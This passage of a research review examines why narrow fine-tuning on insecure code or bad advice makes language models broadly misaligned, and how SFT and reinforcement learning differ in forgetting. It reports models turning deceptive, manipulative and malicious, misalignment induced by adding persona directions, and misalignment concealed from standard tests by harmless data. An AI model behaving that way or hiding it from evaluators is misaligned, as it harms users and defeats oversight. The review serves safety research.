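A related hypothesis is that broad misalignment results from the limited capacity of adapters. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suggests that a small adapter has little room to learn new skills, so fine-tuning instead amplifies a character already in the model that would write insecure code. Misalignment should then peak at intermediate ranks, since a very small adapter learns almost nothing and a very large one can learn the task itself. Across 18 ranks from 2 to 512, misalignment peaked at a rank of around 50. This evidence is suggestive at best, because only about 2% of answers were misaligned, two questions accounted for most of the effect, and misalignment persisted at high ranks, where it should vanish if the hypothesis is right.

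### Blocking the trait during training

Nadaf tested more directly whether the change works through an existing trait. Nadaf first set out to find the trait in the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning, by running each of a set of responses through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. The response was identical both times, so any difference in the hidden states had to come from the description of the speaker.

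The main directions of those differences form a small subspace of the 5,120-dimensional hidden state. Nadaf extracted one subspace for each of four domains, including code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, while random ones would overlap by less than 0.001. Most of the overlap lay outside the directions that distinguish writing styles, such as formal and casual.

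The next step was to remove this subspace from the hidden states at several layers throughout fine-tuning. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace, the operation replaces each hidden state $h$ with

$$h' = h - U U^\top h$$

The term $U U^\top h$ is the part of $h$ that lies in the subspace, so the later layers never receive it. In separate runs, Nadaf left the hidden states alone and removed the subspace from the weight gradient instead, so the trained matrices could not change in those directions.

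| Fine-tuning on bad advice | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 27.7 |
| Persona subspace removed from hidden states | 0.0 |
| Random subspace removed from hidden states | 27.5 |
| No intervention, separate runs | 26.7 |
| Persona subspace removed from weight gradient | 26.6 |

Adding the subspace to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned while the text remained coherent. A random vector of the same length had no such effect.

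Removing the same directions from the gradient did almost nothing. One possible reason is that the existing weights can already write to the subspace, so training only has to change what those weights receive. The runs also differed in which matrices they trained, so the hidden-state and gradient results aren't exactly comparable.

The larger problem is that the successful intervention also eliminated the trained behavior. The model's score for giving bad advice in the domain it was trained on fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf therefore can't tell whether the projection removed a misaligned trait or the model's ability to portray any bad character. In the second case, the training would have had no such ability to draw on, so the absence of broad effects would be expected. The score for the trained behavior also comes from the same alignment ratings as the main result, so it would fall whenever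 alignment rose overall.

Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers. The trait may therefore matter more for learning the behavior than for producing it later, although removing the subspace at that stage may simply be a weaker intervention.

Further evidence from the same model is mixed. A blend of bad data from four domains led to 26.9% misaligned answers, compared with 1.0% for an equally large and varied blend of harmless data, so the harmful content matters. But Nadaf measured how strongly the first weight update would push the model toward misaligned answers, and found that insecure code pushed only slightly harder than the teaching version, by about 7% of the push common to both. An update on ordinary harmless chat pushed harder than either, so much of the early movement evidently has nothing to do with the author's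 apparent intent.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from four open models. The study used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into many separate features. Misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and the assistant's identity. Amplifying single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting them in misaligned models returned the rates to nearly normal.

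They also fine-tuned models on human-written documents, which did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while pairs of instructions and responses derived from the same content did. Training on text by unpleasant people is apparently not enough, and the model may need to be trained to produce that behavior in its own answers to users.

### How far the trait reaches

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the effect of fine-tuning fades with distance from the training data. They took 822 user prompts that a malicious assistant could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and measured how far each prompt's hidden state in the original model was from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts drew more malicious answers. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model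 and dataset. If fine-tuning simply gave the model a new character, we would expect that character to show on every prompt that allows it, regardless of distance.

This figure is the correlation between averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, and individual answers would be harder to predict. The judge's scores also had a correlation of only 0.60 with a human's.

Zhang and colleagues found a compatible pattern in how fine-tuning moves hidden states. They measured how much of each test prompt's original hidden state lay within the main directions of the training prompts. At a middle layer, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how closely the test prompt's later shift resembled the shifts of the training prompts, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, overlap with the training directions explained 26%. The analysis did not measure the harmfulness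 of the answers.

Li and colleagues also prompted the original models to act as an evil character. Some of these models gave more malicious answers than the fine-tuned ones, but their malice didn't vary consistently with a prompt's distance from the training data. The team concludes that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a general evil persona. This result rules out a complete change of character, but it is consistent with a weaker version of the view, in which training strengthens a character that then appears mainly on prompts resembling the training data.

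The form of the data matters too. Li's team rewrote bad advice as short computer functions that returned it, and rewrote insecure code as programming advice. With the content held constant, the code format produced an average of 52.5% less misalignment on general questions than the advice format. General questions are closer to requests for advice than to programming tasks, so this result fits the effect of distance.

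A more serious challenge concerns the claim that different datasets all activate the same trait. Li and colleagues extracted the direction that separates misaligned from aligned answers in each misaligned model. The table compares these directions by cosine similarity.

| Model | Two training sets | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
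| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

In the Olmo model trained on medical advice, removing the model's own direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

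Nadaf reports a similarity of 0.90 between three misaligned models, but this does not necessarily contradict the finding, because all three were trained on advice, and Li and colleagues also find high similarity in that case. The results for code remain unexplained. In Nadaf's study, the original model has a persona subspace that code shares with the other domains, while fine-tuning on code moves Li's Olmo model in a different direction. The studies use different models and methods, and no experiment has yet made both measurements on the same model.

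### Following instructions after training on poems

The broader trait need not be harmful. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two base models on one task at a time, such as writing poems or recipes. Most of the trained models began to answer general requests sensibly, rather than turning every request into the task they were trained on.

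The team had a language model compare each model's answers with those of the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on 1,030 varied examples. Two equally good models would each win 50% of the time. The comparison corrects for answer length.

| Single-task training set | Examples | Wins, Llama 2 7B (%) | Wins, OLMo 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
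| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1 | 6.3 |

When asked how the American states got their names, the model trained on poems explained that most names come from geographical features or early settlers. The mathematics model closely followed the style of its training answers only when a request resembled a mathematics problem. On most other requests, the main trace of its training was the ending used in every training solution, four hash signs and a number. The chess model was the exception and answered nearly everything with a chess game, possibly because the opening moves vary so little, as Hewitt's team suggests.

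Other experiments in the paper suggest that the base models already had most of the ability to follow instructions. Models trained on varied answers without the instructions won about 43% of comparisons, although they were never shown which answer belonged to which request. Even before instruction tuning, Llama 2 gave the right answer to an instruction a higher probability than the answer to a random other instruction in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% afterward.

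Hewitt and colleagues also got Llama 2 to follow instructions without further training, by adjusting its next-token probabilities with three handwritten rules. The rules made the answer more likely to end as it got longer, changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts, and discouraged repetition. This version won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as the best single-task model. Removing any one rule reduced the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

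Narrow training can improve instruction following in a base model and damage it in a chat model, perhaps largely because the two start with different abilities. A base model gains a great deal from learning to reply to a request and then stop, which almost any set of questions and answers teaches. A chat model already does this, so the main things left to learn are the task and the habits peculiar to its answers. Even the best single-task models lost about 70% of comparisons with an ordinary instruction-tuned model, so reaching their level is an improvement for a base model but a large loss for a chat model.

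The contrast with Shi and colleagues' terse models has other causes too. Hewitt's team chose the number of passes through the data by how well the model followed general instructions, which favors the settings that do the least harm. Requests for a poem with a given title are also easy to tell apart from other requests, whereas factual questions resemble much of what users ask. An ignored format constraint may also barely affect a judge's comparison of overall quality. Hewitt and colleagues did not run the same experiment on chat models, so this reconciliation is an inference. Training a base model and its chat version on the same narrow set, then testing both on IFEval, would check it.

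### Doubts about the measurements

Every rate of emergent misalignment depends on a judge and a threshold, and both can distort the result. In Nadaf's experiments, the judge used only about ten values on its 100-point scale, so the share of answers scoring below 30 depended largely on how often it gave one particular score. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rates shift substantially when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual tests can count a loss of ability as misalignment.

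Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark, EMERGE, to reduce these problems. It covers eight kinds of behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with about 400 test items each, and excludes items on the same subject as the training data. Two judges from different model families score every answer. For 12 of the 13 harmful training sets, the team also trained a control model on the same prompts with good answers.

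If a behavior occurs at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ afterwards, its score is the increase as a share of the largest possible increase:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% therefore scores 0.5, while a rise from 0% to 20% scores 0.2. This scoring favors behaviors that were already common. Deception was the largest change for 9 of the 13 training sets, but the original models already showed it on 46% to 70% of the relevant items.

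The table gives averages over the 13 training sets. Ability is the mean of three tests, on science questions, school mathematics and IFEval.

| Model | Misalignment score | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
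| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The control models scored close to zero, so the effect depends on the bad answers. It varies greatly between models, with no clear relation to size. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero result may be because the adapters did not cover parts of its unusual architecture. Lost ability may explain some of Ministral's high score, but it can't explain the scores of models whose ability hardly changed.

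Those stable abilities also limit what the trait view can explain. Several models became considerably more harmful while their average score on three tests, including IFEval, barely changed. In contrast, Shi and colleagues' models lost 45 points on IFEval after training on harmless facts. A new character and a loss of format compliance can evidently occur separately, although a moderate drop on one test could be hard to see in an average of three.

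The eight questions from the original study also miss much of the change in behavior. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to these questions, yet their discrimination score on EMERGE rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behavior. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some of these differences may be chance.

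General questions can also fail to reveal any misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing in harmless data, or training on it afterwards, made models look normal on standard tests. The models were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the harmful training data.

### Predicting the spread before training

If training picks up a trait that already exists in the model, the result should be predictable from the data and the original model. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to predict it in *From Data to Behavior*. They averaged the hidden states of the training examples, multiplied the average by a constant, and added it to the model's hidden states while the model answered test questions. Their datasets look harmless but shift a model's preferences, for example toward pandas as a favorite animal.

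| Qwen3-14B prefers | Before training (%) | Predicted (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The method predicted the right direction in three cases and was badly wrong in the fourth. Its predictions look somewhat more accurate than they should because the team tried a range of constants and reported the best result. On a safety test, the method predicted nearly the same rate of unsafe answers after training on secure code (45.1%) as on insecure code (44.9%). The measured rates were 47.9% for secure code and 45.4% for insecure code, so training on secure code led to slightly more unsafe answers.

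Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, set up a much larger trial with over 5,000 forecasting questions. Each asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset, typically of 1,000 examples, will clearly increase a particular failure, such as flattery or deception. They measured the failures with multiple-choice questions and tested forecasts on datasets and stronger models held out from the forecaster's training.

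Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a random case where the failure increased than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models that only read a sample of the data scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked to forecast their own changes scored 0.45. Reading the data is evidently not enough to predict what a model will learn from it, even when the model is forecasting its own changes.

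The team's system reached 0.801. It uses a language model to rate how consistently the examples in the dataset push toward the failure in question and how broadly they push toward bad behavior. A simple statistical model combines these ratings with how often the failure appeared in earlier training runs and how prone the original model was to it. The rating for a broad push contributed the most, which fits the trait view, while the original model's tendency helped little.

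A score of 0.801 still leaves many errors. The system was right in 69.7% of a balanced set of cases. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, was 0.134. About 22% of the test cases showed an increase, so a forecaster who always answered 22% would get a Brier score of 0.172.

Chen and colleagues also used the system to remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. Fine-tuning on the remaining examples caused less misalignment on multiple-choice questions, but in realistic conversations the benefit was within the margin of error.

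Prediction is easier after a developer has measured the trained behavior in one domain. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter users, with many different training settings. For each pair of domains, the rates of the behavior in the training domain and in the new one fell close to a common line:

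$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, turns 16%, 50% and 84% into about −1, 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is −0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe advice in the new domain 54% of the time. Reducing the medical rate to 50% would lower the rate in the new domain to 31%.

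When the team fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, it explained a median of 67% of the variation for unsafe advice and 94% for flattery. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so the trait spread less only when the model had learned less of it. Training just the last three layers made the line less steep for unsafe advice, so the trait spread less even in models that had learned it well. For flattery, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and the behavior appeared in new domains nearly as often as in the training domain.

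## The view that the training recipe causes the damage

The fourth view is that narrow data do serious damage mainly when the learning rate and the source of training answers are poorly chosen. Researchers could have chosen both differently in every experiment so far. A learning rate that is too high moves the weights farther from the original model than the new task requires. Answers written by people or other models also make the model learn their wording, which may have nothing to do with the task. If this view is right, a lower learning rate and answers close to the model's own should teach the same narrow task with much less damage.

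### Smaller updates

Many reports of severe forgetting come from learning rates of 5 to 20 millionths. In *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a rate of 1 millionth, compared with the 10 millionths Shi and colleagues used for full fine-tuning. One of their datasets, MedCalc, has about 10,100 training examples, each with a patient note, a medical calculation to perform and a worked solution. The table shows scores in percent, and general ability is the average of the scores for IFEval, school mathematics and programming.

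| Model | MedCalc, rate 1 | MedCalc, rate 5 | General ability, rate 1 | General ability, rate 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 | 54.6 | 62.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.8 | 57.8 | 78.4 | 54.3 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.9 | 55.1 | 67.3 | 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 | 55.8 | 69.2 | 38.1 |

On average, the higher learning rate raised MedCalc scores by 2.4 points and lowered general ability by 31.2 points. For each rate, the team tested the copy of the model that did best on MedCalc, as a developer would. Those copies may have had different numbers of updates, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of update size. Even at the lower rate of 1 millionth, fine-tuning probably lowered Gemma's general score by around nine points, since averaging its fine-tuned weights with its original ones raised the score from 67.3 to 76.4.

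The other dataset, ESCI, has 49,000 examples in which the model decides how well a product matches a shopper's search. When the training answers included reasoning, the lower learning rate gave the better balance, as on MedCalc. When the answers were only labels, a rate of 5 millionths did about as well as 1 millionth. This counts against the view that the form of the answers drives the damage, because bare labels are very unlike ordinary chat.

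### Why small steps might help

Lin and colleagues explain these results by treating a language model as a compressor. A model that gives a token the probability $p$ can encode it in $-\log_2 p$ bits, so it needs more bits for text that it predicts badly. Suppose fine-tuning has to save $\Delta$ bits on the new data. Under certain assumptions, the number of extra bits the model then needs for its old data satisfies

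$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \le k_1 \Delta + k_2 \Delta^2 \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each step, measured as a change in the model's probabilities, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. If both constants are 1 and $\Delta$ is 2, the limit is 4 bits at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 2.4 bits at $\lambda = 0.1$. It never falls below 2, however small the steps, which fits the finding that a low rate reduces the damage without always removing it. But this is only an upper limit, and it doesn't prove that large steps actually cause more forgetting.

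A related result is that, for a fixed amount of acceptable damage, the largest safe step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average number of hard tokens (those the model gives a low probability) in a training example. Steps can therefore be five times as large for examples with 4 hard tokens as for examples with 100. A bare label has few tokens of any kind, which would explain why the higher rate was tolerable when training on labels.

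The constants in the first formula depend largely on how far hard tokens move the model. Lin and colleagues therefore designed a method, Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), that gives these tokens less influence. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on token $i$, the method starts from the weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and minimize

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \tau \sum_i w_i \log w_i$$

The first sum favors tokens with a low loss, and the second keeps the weight from concentrating on a few tokens. The solution is proportional to $p_i^{1/\tau}$, where $p_i$ is the model's current probability for the token. In practice, TALR multiplies each token's loss by $p_i^{1/\tau}$, or by a fixed minimum if that is larger, and recalculates the weights at every update. With $\tau$ at 0.5, a token with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.01, unless the minimum is higher.

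The next table compares TALR's results with those of other methods, averaged over the three models. The L2 penalty discourages large changes in the weights, FLOW reweights whole examples by their difficulty, and weight averaging mixes the fine-tuned model with the original.

| Method | MedCalc, rate 1 | General, rate 1 | MedCalc, rate 5 | General, rate 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 | 69.2 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
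| L2 penalty | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.5 | 39.5 |
| FLOW | 46.9 | 69.2 | 55.3 | 45.0 |
| Weight averaging | 19.8 | 72.7 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| TALR | 50.1 | 71.7 | 54.2 | 50.2 |

At the higher learning rate, TALR recovered 12 points of general ability and lost less than two on MedCalc. But ordinary SFT at the lower rate scored within a point of TALR on MedCalc and 19 points higher on general ability. On this evidence, a developer should try a lower learning rate before anything more elaborate.

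TALR also has a built-in drawback, because the hard tokens it gives less weight can be the ones the training is supposed to teach. Most tokens in the MedCalc solutions were easy for the models from the start, with median probabilities close to 1, but one of the hard tokens was the number in a conversion factor for a drug dose.

### Format compliance at a low learning rate

Lin and colleagues averaged IFEval with mathematics and programming, so their main results can't show whether a low learning rate protects format compliance in particular. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports IFEval separately for Qwen3-4B after training on a task in Galician. The first column shows the trained model's win rate against the original model, adjusted for ties, so 50% means no improvement. DFT, a simpler relative of TALR, multiplies each token's loss by the model's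 current probability for that token.

| Training | Success against the original (%) | IFEval (points) | MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 89.0 | −25.1 | −10.4 |
| SFT, small learning rate | 77.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| TALR | 77.5 | −3.5 | −0.8 |
| DFT | 80.0 | +5.2 | +2.3 |

The small learning rate prevented almost all the loss in format compliance, but the model also learned considerably less, with its margin over 50% shrinking from 39 points to 27.5. The tradeoff was better in a second model, where the small learning rate reduced the IFEval loss from 16.7 points to 4.1 and lowered the success rate only from 97% to 94%.

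In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found a larger trade-off when they trained models on the models' own correct answers, at learning rates of 100 or 10 millionths. The lower rate reduced forgetting but didn't reach the same performance on the new task, even after ten passes through the data instead of two. Their lower rate is twice the one that Lin and colleagues found damaging, so there is evidently no single safe rate. The effect of a given rate depends on the model, the data and the number of updates, and Lin and colleagues offer no rule for choosing a rate in advance.

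Shi and colleagues report full fine-tuning at only one learning rate, so it is unclear whether the training recipe caused the damage to their terse models. A learning rate one-tenth as high might have prevented much of the 45-point drop on IFEval, but the models would probably also have learned fewer of the facts over the same 300 updates.

### Forgetting and distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. For mathematics and chemistry, stronger models wrote the SFT answers. The team trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on six general benchmarks, including IFEval.

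At the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and performance on the old benchmarks hardly changed. Reinforcement learning used learning rates from 1e-5 to 5e-5, all well above the rate that Lin and colleagues recommend, so a high rate is not enough to cause severe damage. But the SFT rates also started at 1e-5, so the comparison doesn't cover SFT at lower rates.

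To find out what determines forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small experiment that they could repeat hundreds of times. They trained a simple network on images of handwritten digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. During fine-tuning, the network had to name any digit with the same parity (even or odd) as the one pictured. For a picture of a 4, "0" and "8" were as correct as "4", so many different sets of answers would earn a perfect score.

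Forgetting of the clothing images followed a single curve when the team plotted it against the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original, measured on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ is the fine-tuned one. A quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method produced the model. Changes in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how the team measured them, and changes in the network's internal activations explained 52% to 55%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%. The KL divergence is useful because a developer can measure it without having any of the old tasks.

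If a low learning rate helps, it presumably does so by limiting how much the model's answers change. The weak result for weight changes suggests that how far the weights move matters less.

### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Suppose the original network sees a picture of a 4 and gives the even digits a total probability of 0.8, including 0.1 for "0". Training it to label every even picture "0" moves its predictions far from the original ones. They would stay much closer if the network gave the odd digits zero probability and kept the even digits in their existing proportions.

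In general, let $S$ be the set of correct answers and $q$ any way of answering that is always correct. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log \pi_0(S)$$

where $\pi_0(\cdot \mid S)$ is the original model restricted to correct answers. The last term is the same for every $q$, and the first is zero only if $q$ equals the restricted model. That makes the restricted model the closest perfect solution, at a distance of $-\log 0.8 = 0.22$ in the example. Always answering "0" has a distance of $-\log 0.1 = 2.30$. (This is the reverse of the order in the forgetting curve, but reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well.)

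Sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers produces this restricted distribution. Reinforcement learning does something similar at each update, starting from the model's current answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning converges to the solution closest to the starting model, but their proof assumes conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. It therefore explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result for a real model.

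Researchers tested the idea by calculating which correct labels for the digit task were closest to the original model's predictions, then using those labels for ordinary supervised training. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning produced the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning itself, so the algorithm evidently matters less than the answers the model learns to give.

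Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in another way as well, because it can make wrong answers less likely. The team separated the two differences by training on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| Source of the answers | Learns from correct answers only | Also makes wrong answers less likely |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed data from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

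GRPO, the standard method from the main comparison, samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer against the rest of the group. 1–0 Reinforce trains on the correct samples, and SimPO compares correct and incorrect answers from fixed data. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT, so the benefit came from using the current model's own answers.

Reinforcement learning also seems to preserve more than answer format. The team compared how the original and fine-tuned models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and an equally accurate SFT model scored 0.56.

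### Two directions of KL divergence

Chen and colleagues tested larger models and other tasks and reached the same conclusion about on-policy data. They trained the models on about 10,000 to 13,000 examples of instruction following, MMLU questions or Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The table shows the change in points on the trained task and the average change on the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety tests.

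| Trained task | Model | Trained task, SFT | Trained task, GRPO | Other tasks, SFT | Other tasks, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Llama 3.1 8B | +25.2 | +18.4 | −27.8 | −3.4 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | +24.2 | +17.0 | −5.6 | −0.2 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | +11.1 | +14.6 | −38.5 | +0.2 |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | +9.4 | +8.4 | −14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | Llama 3.1 8B | +25.5 | +60.4 | −36.4 | +0.5 |
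| | Qwen 2.5 7B | +10.4 | +29.2 | −29.2 | +0.3 |

Llama lost 27.8 points on other tasks after SFT, even when the training set was devoted to following instructions. SFT also made it worse at ordinary conversation. On AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended chat, Llama's answers beat GPT-4's in 41.6% of comparisons before training, in none after SFT on Countdown, and in 42.0% after reinforcement learning.

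These results are surprising in one respect, because one would expect SFT to preserve more of the old behavior than reinforcement learning. SFT minimizes the forward KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \| \pi)$ from an ideal model $\pi^*$, which heavily penalizes the trained model for giving a low probability to any answer the ideal model would give. Reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \| \pi^*)$, which penalizes answers the ideal model would avoid but allows the trained model to omit some of the good ones.

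Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with bell curves on a line. The ideal distribution has a large peak on the left for old knowledge and a smaller one on the right for the new task. When the trained distribution has a single peak, which starts on the left, it loses less old knowledge with forward KL than with reverse KL, as expected. By the time it has learned the new task to a set level, its overlap with the old peak, measured from 0 to 1, has fallen by 0.64 with forward KL and 0.70 with reverse KL.

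The result is different when the trained distribution has two peaks, one starting near the old knowledge and the other partway toward the new task. With forward KL, every training sample comes from the new task, so training stretches the second peak toward it and takes probability away from the first, and the overlap with the old peak falls by 0.12. With reverse KL, the samples come from the trained distribution itself, and the second peak moves to the new task while the first hardly changes. Chen and colleagues argue that language models resemble the two-peaked distribution because they already have many kinds of behavior.

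In the same illustration, reverse KL began to cause forgetting too when the team moved the new task farther from the second peak. On-policy training works best when the model can already produce something close to the right answer.

### How recent the answers must be

Generating new answers at every update takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues tested methods that generate them less often. In Self-SFT, the original model writes all the answers before training, and the developer keeps the correct ones. This still caused much more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain on the new task. In Iterative-SFT, the current model writes a new set before each pass through the data. When the new task was instruction following or MMLU, two Qwen models trained this way matched or beat ordinary SFT on it, with little or no forgetting. The answers therefore don't have to be perfectly on-policy to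 limit forgetting, but answers from the original model alone weren't enough.

The failure of Self-SFT is a problem for a simple reading of *RL's Razor*. Correct answers sampled from the original model come from the distribution that the paper's proof identifies as the closest solution. Yet a small Llama model lost 34.6 points on MMLU after Self-SFT, more than the 28.9 it lost after training on a larger model's answers. Its KL divergence from the original was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO, so it can't have settled on the closest solution. A likely reason is that it trained repeatedly on a fixed sample at a learning rate of 0.0001 and kept fitting the random quirks of that sample. If so, the size of the updates and the source of the answers can't be treated as separate causes.

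The KL divergence also predicted forgetting less well in these experiments. Its correlation with the loss on other tasks was 0.52, so it accounted for about 27% of the variation. After Self-SFT on MMLU, a small Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks with a divergence of only 3.0, while GRPO on Countdown produced a loss of 0.9 points with a divergence of 34.9. Divergences may not be comparable across tasks because answers differ in length, but even within the MMLU experiments, Self-SFT had a smaller divergence than SFT and a larger loss.

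### Facts the model doesn't know

New facts are a hard case for this view because a model that doesn't know an answer will rarely produce it by chance, so reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward. Self-distillation avoids this problem by using two copies of the model. The first answers the question, and the second, which has a correct answer in its prompt, supplies the probabilities that the first should have given at each token. The training remains on-policy because the first copy writes the text.

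Shi and colleagues compared this method with several others. The figures are averages over the six combinations of model and subject, and the general loss is the mean decline on the five benchmarks.

| Method | Facts learned (points) | General loss (points) | Loss per point learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 15.2 | 28.1 | 1.8 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 8.5 | 14.2 | 1.7 |
| Answers rewritten by the original model | 12.7 | 11.5 | 0.9 |
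| KL penalty on the new answers | 14.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 |
| DFT | 2.9 | 30.6 | 10.6 |

Self-distillation halved the damage, but it also taught little more than half as many facts, so the damage per fact barely changed. An older technique, in which the original model rewrites the answers before training, did less damage and taught more facts, although its data were less on-policy. The results for Self-SFT and Iterative-SFT would suggest the opposite. The rewritten answers may have been closer in style to the model's normal ones, while the copy that was given a correct answer may have passed on some of that answer's brevity.

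Style seems to matter apart from correctness. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 80,000 programming examples. Training on answers written by a stronger model lowered its score on one programming benchmark from 55.1% to 41.3%. When the stronger model wrote only the substance of each solution, and Qwen wrote the connecting phrases and the final answer, the score rose to 62.9%. However, training on Qwen's own versions of the stronger model's answers gave 51.5%, still below the original 55.1%, so familiar wording isn't enough to prevent a drop. These scores are for the trained task, so they are weak evidence about forgetting on other tasks.

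The KL penalty is a more direct test of *RL's Razor*, since it discourages the model from moving away from the original model on the new task. It reduced the average loss by a quarter but hardly helped with format compliance, which fell by 43.3 points, against 44.9 under ordinary SFT. The penalty applied only to the short training answers, whereas the KL divergence in the forgetting curve also covers the longer answers that the original model would have written. A heavier penalty might also have worked better. Still, the result shows that holding a model close to its old probabilities on narrow data can leave most of the damage to its performance on other prompts.

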